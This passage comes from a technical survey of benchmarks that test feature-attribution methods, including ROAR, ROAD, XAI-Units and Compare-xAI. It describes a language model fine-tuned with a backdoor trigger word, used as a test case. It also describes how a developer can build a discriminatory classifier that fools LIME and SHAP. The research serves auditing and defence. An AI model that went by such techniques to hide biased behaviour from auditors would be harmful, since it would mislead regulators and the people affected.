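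Yang and Kim also tried to vary the dog's importance gradually. They trained ten scene models, pasting dogs into one scene class for the first, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests helps a model recognize them, but it no longer helps once dogs appear in every class. When they removed the dog from bamboo-forest pictures, accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points for the models with dogs in one to six classes, and by 2 points at most for the rest. The dog's importance therefore dropped sharply between six and seven classes instead of declining steadily.

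### BAM's three metrics

Let $g_c(f,x)$ be the average attribution that a method gives to region $c$ of picture $x$ under model $f$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $G_c(f)$ be the average of $g_c$ over correctly classified pictures. The model contrast score compares the object's attribution under the object model $f_o$ and the scene model $f_s$:

$$\text{MCS} = G_c(f_o) - G_c(f_s)$$

Comparing two models guards against a method that gives every pixel a low score. Such a method would do well if the test checked only whether the dog gets little credit for the scene model's prediction.

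The input dependence rate concerns the scene model alone. Removing the object slightly raised this model's accuracy, and for most pictures its confidence, so the object should get less credit than the scenery it covers. The rate is the share of pictures for which this holds:

$$\text{IDR} = \Pr\big[\,g_c(f_s, x_{\text{with}}) < g_c(f_s, x_{\text{without}})\,\big]$$

A random region scores about 50%. One minus the rate is the share of false positives, which are pictures where a less important feature gets more credit.

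For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim start with a pasted dog and adjust its pixels until the model's output is nearly the same with the dog as without it. In one example, the output scores moved by a distance of 0.2, while the whole set of scores had a length of 31.9. Let $a$ be the region's attribution without the adjusted dog and $b$ its attribution with the dog in place. The rate is the share of pictures in which the two differ by less than a fraction $t$ of $a$, set at 10%:

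$$\text{IIR} = \Pr\big[\,|b - a| < t\,a\,\big]$$

### Which methods gave false positives

The comparison included three methods not yet described. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. TCAV scores concepts, such as "dog", instead of pixels. It represents a concept as a direction in the network's activations and measures how much a class depends on that concept.

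TCAV had the highest model contrast score, closely followed by Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation barely responded to the dog's importance, and the edges of the dog stayed visible in its maps for all ten scene models. The two tests on single pictures do not apply to TCAV. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the fewest false positives on input dependence. In over 80% of pictures with adjusted dogs, most methods attributed much more importance to the dog than to the scenery it covered, but Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. The plain gradient had a low model contrast score, so Grad-CAM was the only pixel method that did well on all three metrics.

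Some of the false positives on the adjusted dogs may not be mistakes, because an unchanged output does not establish that the model ignores the dog. For example, if $f = x_1 - x_2$ and both pixels rise from 1 to 6, the output stays at 0, while integrated gradients with a black baseline goes from $(1,-1)$ to $(6,-6)$. Those attributions are correct, because each pixel has a large effect and the two effects cancel. But Yang and Kim kept only the positive attributions, which rise sixfold in this example.

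BAM tests only for false positives. Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on pasted pictures does not guarantee success on natural ones, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Their results date from 2019, and later tests used models that depend on a spurious background, a fault closer to those found in practice.

For text, researchers can know which part of the input matters without pasting anything in. *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) uses models that judge whether a passage answers a question, and treats the sentence containing the answer as the correct explanation. Removing that sentence lowered the models' confidence far more than removing the rest of the passage. This works because the task determines which part of the input matters, which is seldom true of photographs.

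### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker's team needed no special pictures. Their benchmark, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", works on any image dataset:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. The share replaced is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
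4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

A lower accuracy is supposed to indicate a better attribution. Earlier pixel-removal tests stopped after the second step and scored the original classifier on the altered images. Hooker and colleagues showed the problem with this by removing pixels at random. Their ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network failed because it had never seen images full of grey dots.

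This also provided a random control. An attribution method should find pixels whose removal lowers accuracy more than removing random ones. Hooker's team added a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in an image without using any model. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks on ImageNet.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
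| Sobel edge filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

With 50% and 90% of pixels removed, the three basic methods did worse than random pixels, and in most cases worse than even the edge filter. The methods in the last two rows, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Both compute gradients on 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did no better than random.

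The basic methods failed partly because Hooker's team ranked pixels from the most positive attribution to the most negative, so a pixel with a strong negative effect counted as the least important. Squaring the attributions first, which ranks pixels by size alone, made all three methods slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared still did far better, but they noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

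### What retraining hides

ROAR can give a perfect explanation a bad score if the same information is in two places. Suppose two features are identical and the original model uses only one. A correct attribution assigns importance to that one, but a model retrained without it learns from the other and is just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. They measure accuracy at several levels of removal, hoping a sudden drop will reveal the redundancy. Such a drop would show that copies exist, but not which one the original model used.

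Yang and Kim object that retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. Hooker's team reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. Their own demonstration on artificial data suggests that the problem is more serious. It has 16 features and a label that depends on a hidden number $z$:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

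Here $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise, $a$ and $d$ are fixed lists of coefficients, and only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero. The team ranked the 12 features that do not contain $z$ as the most important, which is the worst possible ranking under the labelling rule. Without retraining, removing these features quickly ruined a linear model's accuracy, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed high until all 12 had been removed. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR.

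But the 12 features are suppressors, like the weight of the empty box. The noise $\eta$ runs through all 16 features and is much stronger than the signal, so the fitted model depends on the 12 to subtract it from the other four. After retraining, a new model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. ROAR's result was correct by data ground truth, but the test without retraining was closer by model ground truth.

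*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the retrained network can also learn from the shape and position of the removed region, not only from the pixels that remain. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good attribution marks the object, and removing it leaves a grey patch on the same side. The retrained network can classify the picture from the patch's position, so accuracy does not fall and the good attribution gets a bad score.

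### ROAD: filling the holes

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an attribution had selected. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

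They describe the problem with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ tells us about $B$. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask, and the third is the class information the mask would add beyond what the altered image already contains. If every removed pixel has the same grey value, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and all of the mask's class information is included in the left side.

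Their benchmark, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes hard to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of $\tfrac16$ for each of the four direct neighbours and $\tfrac1{12}$ for each of the diagonal ones. When some neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It also adds a little random noise to keep a network from detecting the averages.

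Rong and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of removal. If an attribution is good, accuracy should fall steeply when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are removed first, so the two orders should give similar rankings of the methods. The correlation between the two rankings of eight methods was −0.01 with a fixed grey value and retraining, and 0.61 with the averages. The averages also made retraining nearly unnecessary, since rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 for highest-first removal and 0.94 for lowest-first. Without retraining, testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

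The new filling also changed the rankings. Under highest-first removal, SmoothGrad came last among four versions of integrated gradients with grey filling, but first with the averages. VarGrad came last with the averages. The ranking with the averages is nearly the opposite of what Hooker's team had found on ImageNet, though the images here are different and much smaller. The ROAR table is therefore best read as a 2018 result about one way of removing pixels, and it gives little reason to choose VarGrad today.

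Agreement between the two orders of removal does not prove that either is right, because both could share a bias. Rong and colleagues report that some inconsistencies remain. They suggest that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones.

### Random blocks and blurred maps

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; workshop version 2026) has since revealed a shared bias by comparing two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. One removed random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. With half of the area removed, retrained networks classified 70.99% of the birds correctly when the pixels were scattered and 28.15% when they formed a rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 61.95% and 5.33%.

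Removing a random rectangle uses no more information about a model than removing scattered random pixels, yet ROAR would rate the rectangle as an excellent explanation. This is because a solid block removes everything in its area, whereas the neighbours of scattered pixels still show most of what was there. Hooker's team noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared also removed pixels in large patches. Some of their lead over random pixels therefore probably came from the shape of the removed area, and a random rectangle would have been a fairer control.

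Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of various attribution methods. A blur is computed from the map alone, so it cannot add information about the model. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, often by small amounts. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy across methods, depending on the dataset and the level of removal. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of the best-scoring methods.

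The blurring result is weaker evidence than the rectangle result. Averaging noisy measurements often gives a better estimate, so a blurred map could rank regions more accurately even though it contains no new information. However, Song's team prove that ROAR scores can improve while an explanation becomes worthless. In their example, the label is the first of two coin flips, some models rely on the first coin and others on the second, and the attribution correctly identifies which coin each model uses. Removing that coin removes the information about the label only when it is the first coin. An attribution that selects the first coin for every model scores higher because removing that coin always removes the information about the label.

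ROAD's way of filling in removed pixels doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 images have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the neighbours restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly, but it cannot restore the middle of a large hole. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores and not ranking methods by ROAR alone, but they don't advise against using either benchmark.

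### Do removal metrics agree?

Tests without retraining have remained in use. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes deletion and insertion as the two most popular fidelity metrics, and both use the original network. Deletion replaces the highest-ranked pixels step by step and records how quickly the score for the predicted class falls. Insertion starts from a blank image, puts the highest-ranked pixels back first and records how quickly the score rises.

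Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on an ImageNet classifier, replacing the removed pixels with zeros, averages, noise, shuffled patches and other values. The methods' deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement. The researchers prove that this happens even for a linear model, where gradient times input is optimal if removal means setting a feature to zero, and the plain gradient is optimal if it means adding noise. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1,5)$, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so $x_2$ is more important. If equal noise is added to each feature instead, $x_1$ is more important because its noise changes the output three times as much.

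Changing the replacement hardly affected insertion rankings. This stability doesn't necessarily recommend the metric, because the test starts with an image that has no content, and 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. Picard's team explain that the rankings are stable because the best methods are those that reach images similar to the training data in the fewest steps. None of the replacements they tested both removed information well and kept the images familiar to the network. They propose a generated image that brings the network's second-to-last layer to zero, and they report that it improves this trade-off.

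Other comparisons reach similar conclusions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, finds that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank methods differently. It also cites an experiment by Poppi and colleagues in which Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map, outscored leading methods on existing metrics. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) finds that metrics that alter pixels step by step tend to rank methods alike, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that evaluates each method across multiple settings, which guards against one unlucky choice of setting but does not remove a bias common to all of them.

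Metrics can also disagree without any fault in the measurement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that some well-known metrics can put the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of these are standard for text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when the selected words are deleted, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept:

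$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its prediction and $R$ is the set of selected words. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Suppose a model gives the review "Funny, never dull" a 0.9 probability of being positive. It gives 0.8 to "funny" alone, 0.7 to "never dull", 0.5 to "never" and 0.3 to "funny, dull". "Funny" is the better explanation by sufficiency (0.1 against 0.4) and "never" is the better one by comprehensiveness (0.6 against 0.2), although both metrics describe the model correctly.

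Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness alone is not enough and that people must justify their choice of metric by how they will use the explanation. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the decision. The argument works for "funny" and "never", but it does not justify a metric that gives a random rectangle a high score, because no use would call for that. Their framework covers only tests of a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR.

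### Optimising the metric itself

If a removal metric measured the quality of an explanation, a computer could search for the explanation with the best score, and nobody would need LIME or SHAP. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) did this search for a language model that classifies film reviews. They looked for the word ranking with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every number of words removed or kept. A review has 19 words on average, which can be ranked in about $10^{17}$ ways, so they used a beam search. It tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best beginnings, extends each by one word, and repeats until the ranking is complete.

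The search scored 0.720 and ran slightly faster than LIME, the best existing method, which scored 0.649. Zhou and Shah then tested whether the winning explanations were correct. They gave the reviews random new labels and planted words that matched the labels, so that a model trained on these reviews had to use the planted words. In one version they added a single word such as "terrible" or "excellent", and in another a whole sentence such as "A total waste of time." In a third, they replaced common words, such as by changing "a", "an" and "the" to "a" for one label and "the" for the other. The last four columns of the table give the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top.

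| Method | Removal score | Added word | Added sentence, both labels | Added sentence, one label | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.469 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
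| Gradient | 0.218 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The search found every word that was planted on its own, but when reviews with both labels had added sentences, it missed a third of the words in those sentences. The plain gradient did slightly better on them, although its removal score was less than a third of the search's. Zhou and Shah attribute this to how the metric works. Deleting "A total waste of time." from a negative review does not produce a positive one, because positive reviews have their own planted sentence. When only one label had added sentences, deleting them did turn one kind of review into the other, and the search beat every other method.

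In Zhou and Shah's tests, the search was about as good as its rivals at finding planted words, and all the methods struggled with the harder cases. They view these results favourably and recommend the search to practitioners. They also point out that a method can optimise a removal metric directly, because the metric uses only the model and the explanation, whereas only the tester knows the planted words.

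*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same idea to images, directly optimising the area under the insertion and deletion curves. It evaluates the results with two ways of altering pixels because the scores depend on how pixels are altered. Since such a method is built to score well on these curves, a high score cannot serve as evidence that the explanation is correct.

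## XAI-Units: small networks with known answers

A unit test runs one small part of a program on an input whose correct output the programmer already knows, so a failure points to a particular fault. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to feature attribution. They pair each synthetic table with a small neural network whose weights they set by hand. The network has one kind of behaviour and follows the table's rule exactly, whereas a trained network might not. If the expected answer is right, a wrong attribution must therefore come from the method or its software.

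### One test by hand

A unit test needs a model, an input, a baseline and an expected answer. For example, the network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which is flat above $x = 1$, outputs 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 2$. Since $x$ is the only feature, it must account for the whole change, so its attribution should be 1.

Integrated gradients gives 1 and passes. Gradient times input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$ and fails, because the network is flat at $x = 2$.

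### The behaviours in the benchmark

The simplest network in XAI-Units computes a weighted sum of its features, which every method should explain correctly. The others are harder:

- **Cancelling features.** One feature switches off the effect of another. A medical model might treat a normal temperature as a good sign unless the patient has just taken a drug against fever.
- **A meaningful zero.** A value of 0 carries information, as a heart rate of 0 does.
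- **Interaction.** A yes/no feature sets the weight of another feature. Salary, for example, might count differently for old and young loan applicants.
- **Irrelevant features.** Some features raise the scores of all classes equally, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.
- **A discontinuity.** The slope jumps at one point, as it does for $\max(0, x-100)$ at $x = 100$.
- **AND and OR.** The network computes a logical formula on true and false inputs.

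For most of these, Lee and colleagues define the expected attribution by ablation, as the change in output when a feature's value is replaced by zero. When two features affect each other, they also have to choose the order in which to add them. For example, one simple network with cancelling features computes $\max(0, x - 10c)$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and $c$ is 0 or 1. At $x = 1$, $c = 1$, the output is 0. Starting with both features at 0, the benchmark first sets $x$ to 1, which raises the output from 0 to 1, and then sets $c$ to 1, which lowers it back to 0. The expected attribution is therefore $(1, -1)$.

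Exact Shapley values average over both orders. If $c$ comes first, neither feature changes the output, so the average is $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, which the benchmark counts as an error. For interactions, the benchmark uses the opposite order, adding the yes/no feature first, while the other feature is still zero. When salary is zero, its weight makes no difference, so the expected attribution for age is always zero, even if changing the applicant's age would change the decision. People could reasonably disagree with that answer.

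### Results by behaviour

Lee's team tested seven methods on 1,000 rows per table and repeated each experiment five times. They also trained ordinary networks, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, on the same tables. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders. DeepLIFT compares a network's activations on the input with those on a baseline and passes the difference in output back through the layers. The table below leaves out a second version of LIME. Each cell gives the mean error on the hand-built network, followed by the error on the trained one.

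| Behaviour | DeepLIFT | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.001 |
| Cancelling features | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.179 / 0.253 |
| Meaningful zero | 0.000 / 0.351 | 11.899 / 0.953 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.000 / 0.247 |
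| Interaction | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.099 / 0.104 |
| Irrelevant features | 62.915 / 0.002 | 0.000 / 0.005 | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.007 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.004 |
| Discontinuity | 1.896 / 17.510 | 1.896 / 96.579 | 1.896 / 17.943 | 2.089 / 4.652 | 0.825 / 0.999 | 1.972 / 55.196 |
| AND | 0.000 / 0.045 | 0.094 / 0.066 | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.355 / 0.187 | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.064 / 0.072 |
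| OR | 0.000 / 0.033 | 3.287 / 0.066 | 0.000 / 0.034 | 0.352 / 0.180 | 0.010 / 0.034 | 0.064 / 0.063 |

The rows use different metrics, so errors are comparable only within a row. The discontinuity row, which has no expected answer, tests stability by measuring how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly.

The three gradient-based methods did worse on cancelling features in the hand-built network than in the trained ones. Lee and colleagues explain that the cancellation pushes the hand-built network's gradients to zero, so neither feature gets any credit. They suspect that trained networks spread the behaviour over many neurons, which leaves some gradients nonzero.

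This cannot be the whole explanation for integrated gradients, because the method gives the same result for any two networks that compute the same function. The functions must therefore differ somewhere. $x(1-c)$ and $\max(0, x - 10c)$ agree on every possible row of the table, where $c$ is always 0 or 1, but they differ at values such as $c = 0.5$, which lie on the path from baseline to input. At $x = 1$, $c = 1$, integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ for $x(1-c)$ and $(0,0)$ for $\max(0, x - 10c)$. The score therefore depends partly on how a network behaves on inputs that never occur.

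The same thing probably happens with interactions. Integrated gradients was perfect on the hand-built network, but on the trained networks its error was 0.084, slightly higher than Shapley sampling's 0.074. The trained networks also don't fit the rule perfectly, which adds some error for every method. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not hold for real ones, and the ranking here changed even between two kinds of small network. Benchmarks for circuit methods use larger hand-built models, including transformers built from programs.

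Lee's team attribute the weak results of Kernel SHAP and LIME to their linear regressions, which fit non-linear models badly. That is plausible for LIME, but Kernel SHAP estimates the same values as Shapley sampling, and with enough samples its regression recovers them for any model. On AND, Shapley sampling had an error of 0.010 and Kernel SHAP had 0.355, so the more likely cause is that Kernel SHAP used too few samples.

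The published formula for the meaningful-zero test conflicts with the test's purpose. Lee and colleagues want a heart rate of zero to get a nonzero attribution, but their formula replaces the value with zero and records the change in output. Replacing zero with zero changes nothing, so the formula gives zero. Unless the software uses a different baseline, the five methods with perfect scores gave the zero attribution that the test was meant to detect.

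### The fault in Captum's DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on irrelevant features, with a standard deviation of 80.5 over the five runs, while every other method scored 0.000. Lee's team had used the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods, and they investigated the cause of the error.

The network in this test computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

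$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If an irrelevant feature adds 2 to every logit, the numerator and denominator of the softmax both grow by a factor of $e^2$. The probabilities stay the same, so the feature should get zero attribution. A method's error is the average squared attribution it gives to such features.

The paper that introduced DeepLIFT suggests explaining the logits instead of the probabilities, then normalising each feature's contribution to a class by subtracting its average contribution to all the classes. The irrelevant feature contributes 2 to every logit, so its average is 2 and its normalised contribution is 0.

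Captum instead normalised contributions to the probabilities, not contributions to the logits. When Lee and colleagues explained the logits without normalising, the error fell from 62.9 to 0.991. When they also normalised, it fell to 0.000. DeepLIFT passes the test when implemented as its inventors described, so the fault was in Captum's implementation.

On trained networks, the same faulty code had an error of only 0.002, the second lowest in its row, so a developer who tested it only there would have had no reason to suspect it. This is good evidence for hand-built tests. It doesn't depend on the disputed choices of order and baseline, because the irrelevant features cannot affect the probabilities under any definition.

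### Pictures and a trigger word

XAI-Units also includes pictures of shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, but it has no hand-built networks for them. Lee's team instead trained a convolutional network, which processes a picture through small neighbourhoods, and a vision transformer, which can compare distant patches directly. In the balanced set, where every object appears equally often on every background, 94–96% of the convolutional network's attribution fell on the object, compared with 68–71% for the transformer. When backgrounds gave away the class, these figures dropped to about 50% and 49–58%, respectively.

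Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer did worse on the balanced pictures because it has no built-in preference for nearby pixels. But it is unclear whether the methods explained the transformer badly or the transformer used the background. When a test uses only trained models, a low score can again result from either the method or the model.

For text, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a rare English word appears in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. A second version favours the trigger response more strongly. Both versions responded to the trigger word every time, but the second lost much of its general ability. It solved 8.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with about 50% for the first.

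The trigger word is the expected explanation of the Chinese character. The metric is roughly that word's share of all positive attribution. Feature ablation, which replaces one piece of the prompt at a time with a blank, did best.

| Method | First version | More deterministic version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
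| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank the same way on both versions. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did badly because its path runs through points between words, where no real input exists.

Feature ablation directly measures what happens when a word is removed, so its score of 0.078 needs more explanation. The metric may penalise long prompts. Suppose removing the trigger word lowers the model's score for the response by 5, and removing any one of 200 ordinary words lowers it by 0.3. The trigger word is by far the most important, but its share of the total is only $5/65$, or 0.077. The method could then have ranked the trigger word first and still scored low because the model has many small effects.

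### Answers from additive models

The trouble with expected answers for interacting features is that someone must decide how to split the credit. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), Carmichael and Scheirer avoid this by using models that are sums of separate parts:

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})$$

Each part $f_j$ uses only the features in a group $D_j$. In $F = x_1x_2 + \log x_3$, for example, the first part uses $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second uses $x_3$. The value of each part is its true contribution. To test an attribution, Carmichael and Scheirer add up the credit for $x_1$ and $x_2$, however the method divides it between them, and compare the total with $x_1x_2$. They then compare the credit for $x_3$ with $\log x_3$.

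They also convert the explanations to the same units. LIME's weights are slopes, so they multiply each by the feature's value. SHAP measures contributions relative to an average, so they add the average back. Without these conversions, a correct explanation could get a bad score, as Shapley values do on XAI-Bench's infidelity metric.

The test becomes weaker when the groups overlap. In $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, both terms share $x_2$, so all three features form one group and the test checks only their total attribution. A method could give all the credit to $x_1$ and still pass.

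On 2,000 synthetic models, the errors of all five methods grew with the number of features and with the number and size of the interactions. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the harder models, which is the only reason it seemed to improve as models gained features. SHAP did best overall. On neural networks trained on the COMPAS data, its average cosine distance from the true contributions was 0.001 (0 means the two point in the same direction), compared with 0.062 for LIME and 0.274 for MAPLE.

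SHAP's success follows partly from how it defines a contribution. If a model is a sum of single-feature parts and SHAP treats the features as independent, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is exactly $f_i(x_i)$ minus the average of $f_i$. Adding the average back gives the expected answer. SHAPR, which accounts for correlations, did worse. Its error on an additive model of Boston house prices was 0.111, compared with 0.001 for SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer call this surprising, since SHAPR is meant to improve on SHAP. It probably happens because SHAPR gives some credit to features that are only correlated with the ones the model uses. This improves a method's score on XAI-Bench's Shapley metric but counts as an error in the additive test.

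Even so, the growing errors on interactions are concerning. As Carmichael and Scheirer point out, ordinary neural networks have more interactions than these additive models, so a method that fails on the additive models is unlikely to do better on ordinary networks.

### A suite of published failures

Researchers had published many small cases in which SHAP, LIME or a similar method gave a wrong answer, but each paper tested only a few methods. In *Compare-xAI*, Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022) gathered 22 such cases into one test suite and ran more than 16 methods on them. They left out cases in which two opposite explanations could both be right, and any that methods would fail for the same reason as another case.

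Each test checks a pattern instead of exact numbers. In one, a model outputs 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and otherwise 0. The two symptoms affect the output in the same way, so they should get equal importance. In another, a cough adds 10 more, so it should rank above fever. A third uses pictures of handwritten digits, in which some pixels near the edge are always black and should get no importance. Checking patterns avoids arguments over how to split credit, but patterns are easier to satisfy by accident. For example, an explanation that gave zero importance to both cough and fever would pass the first test.

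Belaid and colleagues run every method once, with its default settings, to reproduce what an ordinary user would do. A failure may therefore come from a poor default or an unlucky run. The suite groups its tests into five categories and averages them into one score. The later conference version, *Compare-xAI* (2023), has 11 tests in four categories and covers 13 methods.

In the 2022 results, LIME had the highest overall score, 82.0, ahead of Kernel SHAP with 79.3. But LIME's category scores were 89.0, 0, 99.7, 98.5 and 40.9, and 82.0 is their average without the zero. Including the zero lowers LIME's average to 65.6, which puts it below Kernel SHAP. The overall scores of MAPLE and the random explanations are too high for the same reason.

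### Models that hide their bias

LIME's zero came from a test based on *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019), which showed that someone could build a discriminatory classifier whose explanations look harmless. LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on altered copies of a record, many of which look nothing like real data. A dishonest developer can exploit this difference by building a model that discriminates against real people but appears fair on the altered copies.

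The team started with classifiers that used only race or only gender, on data about reoffending, crime rates and credit. They then made deceptive versions that shifted the explanations towards a harmless feature. When there was one such feature, LIME ranked it first in every test case on the reoffending and crime data and in 91% of cases on the credit data. SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive feature first in 84% of cases on the reoffending data, 100% on crime rates and 85% on credit.

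The deceptive models aimed at LIME made the same decisions as the original biased classifiers on every real test record. Those aimed at SHAP agreed with the originals on only 75% to 91% of records. SHAP was harder to fool when the model used two innocent features. The sensitive feature was then no longer ranked first in 67% of cases on the reoffending data and 71% on the crime-rate data.

Compare-xAI's version of this test gives full marks if race still ranks first and fewer the lower it falls. LIME scored 0 and Kernel SHAP 11.1, both worse than random explanations, which scored 50.0. Unlike the errors on AND or cancelling features, this failure requires a developer who intends to deceive. It matters most for regulators and auditors, who cannot assume that the developer is honest.

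*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a partial defence that detects such models and improves their explanations. It reduced the problem on several datasets. Defending SHAP was easier than defending LIME because SHAP's altered records are more realistic.

### What the usual axioms do not guarantee

Integrated gradients passes the test on the flat network because it is complete, which means that its attributions add up to the difference in output between baseline and input. But completeness reveals little about what the model does near the input. Consider three functions:

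$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x), \qquad g(x) = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad h(x) = 2x - 3\max(0, x-1)$$

The functions $f$, $g$ and $h$ all equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, so every complete method with baseline 0 gives $x$ an attribution of 1 in each case. If $x$ rises slightly above 2, $f$ stays the same, $g$ rises and $h$ falls. You therefore can't tell from the attribution whether a higher $x$ would give a higher output, since this happens only for $g$.

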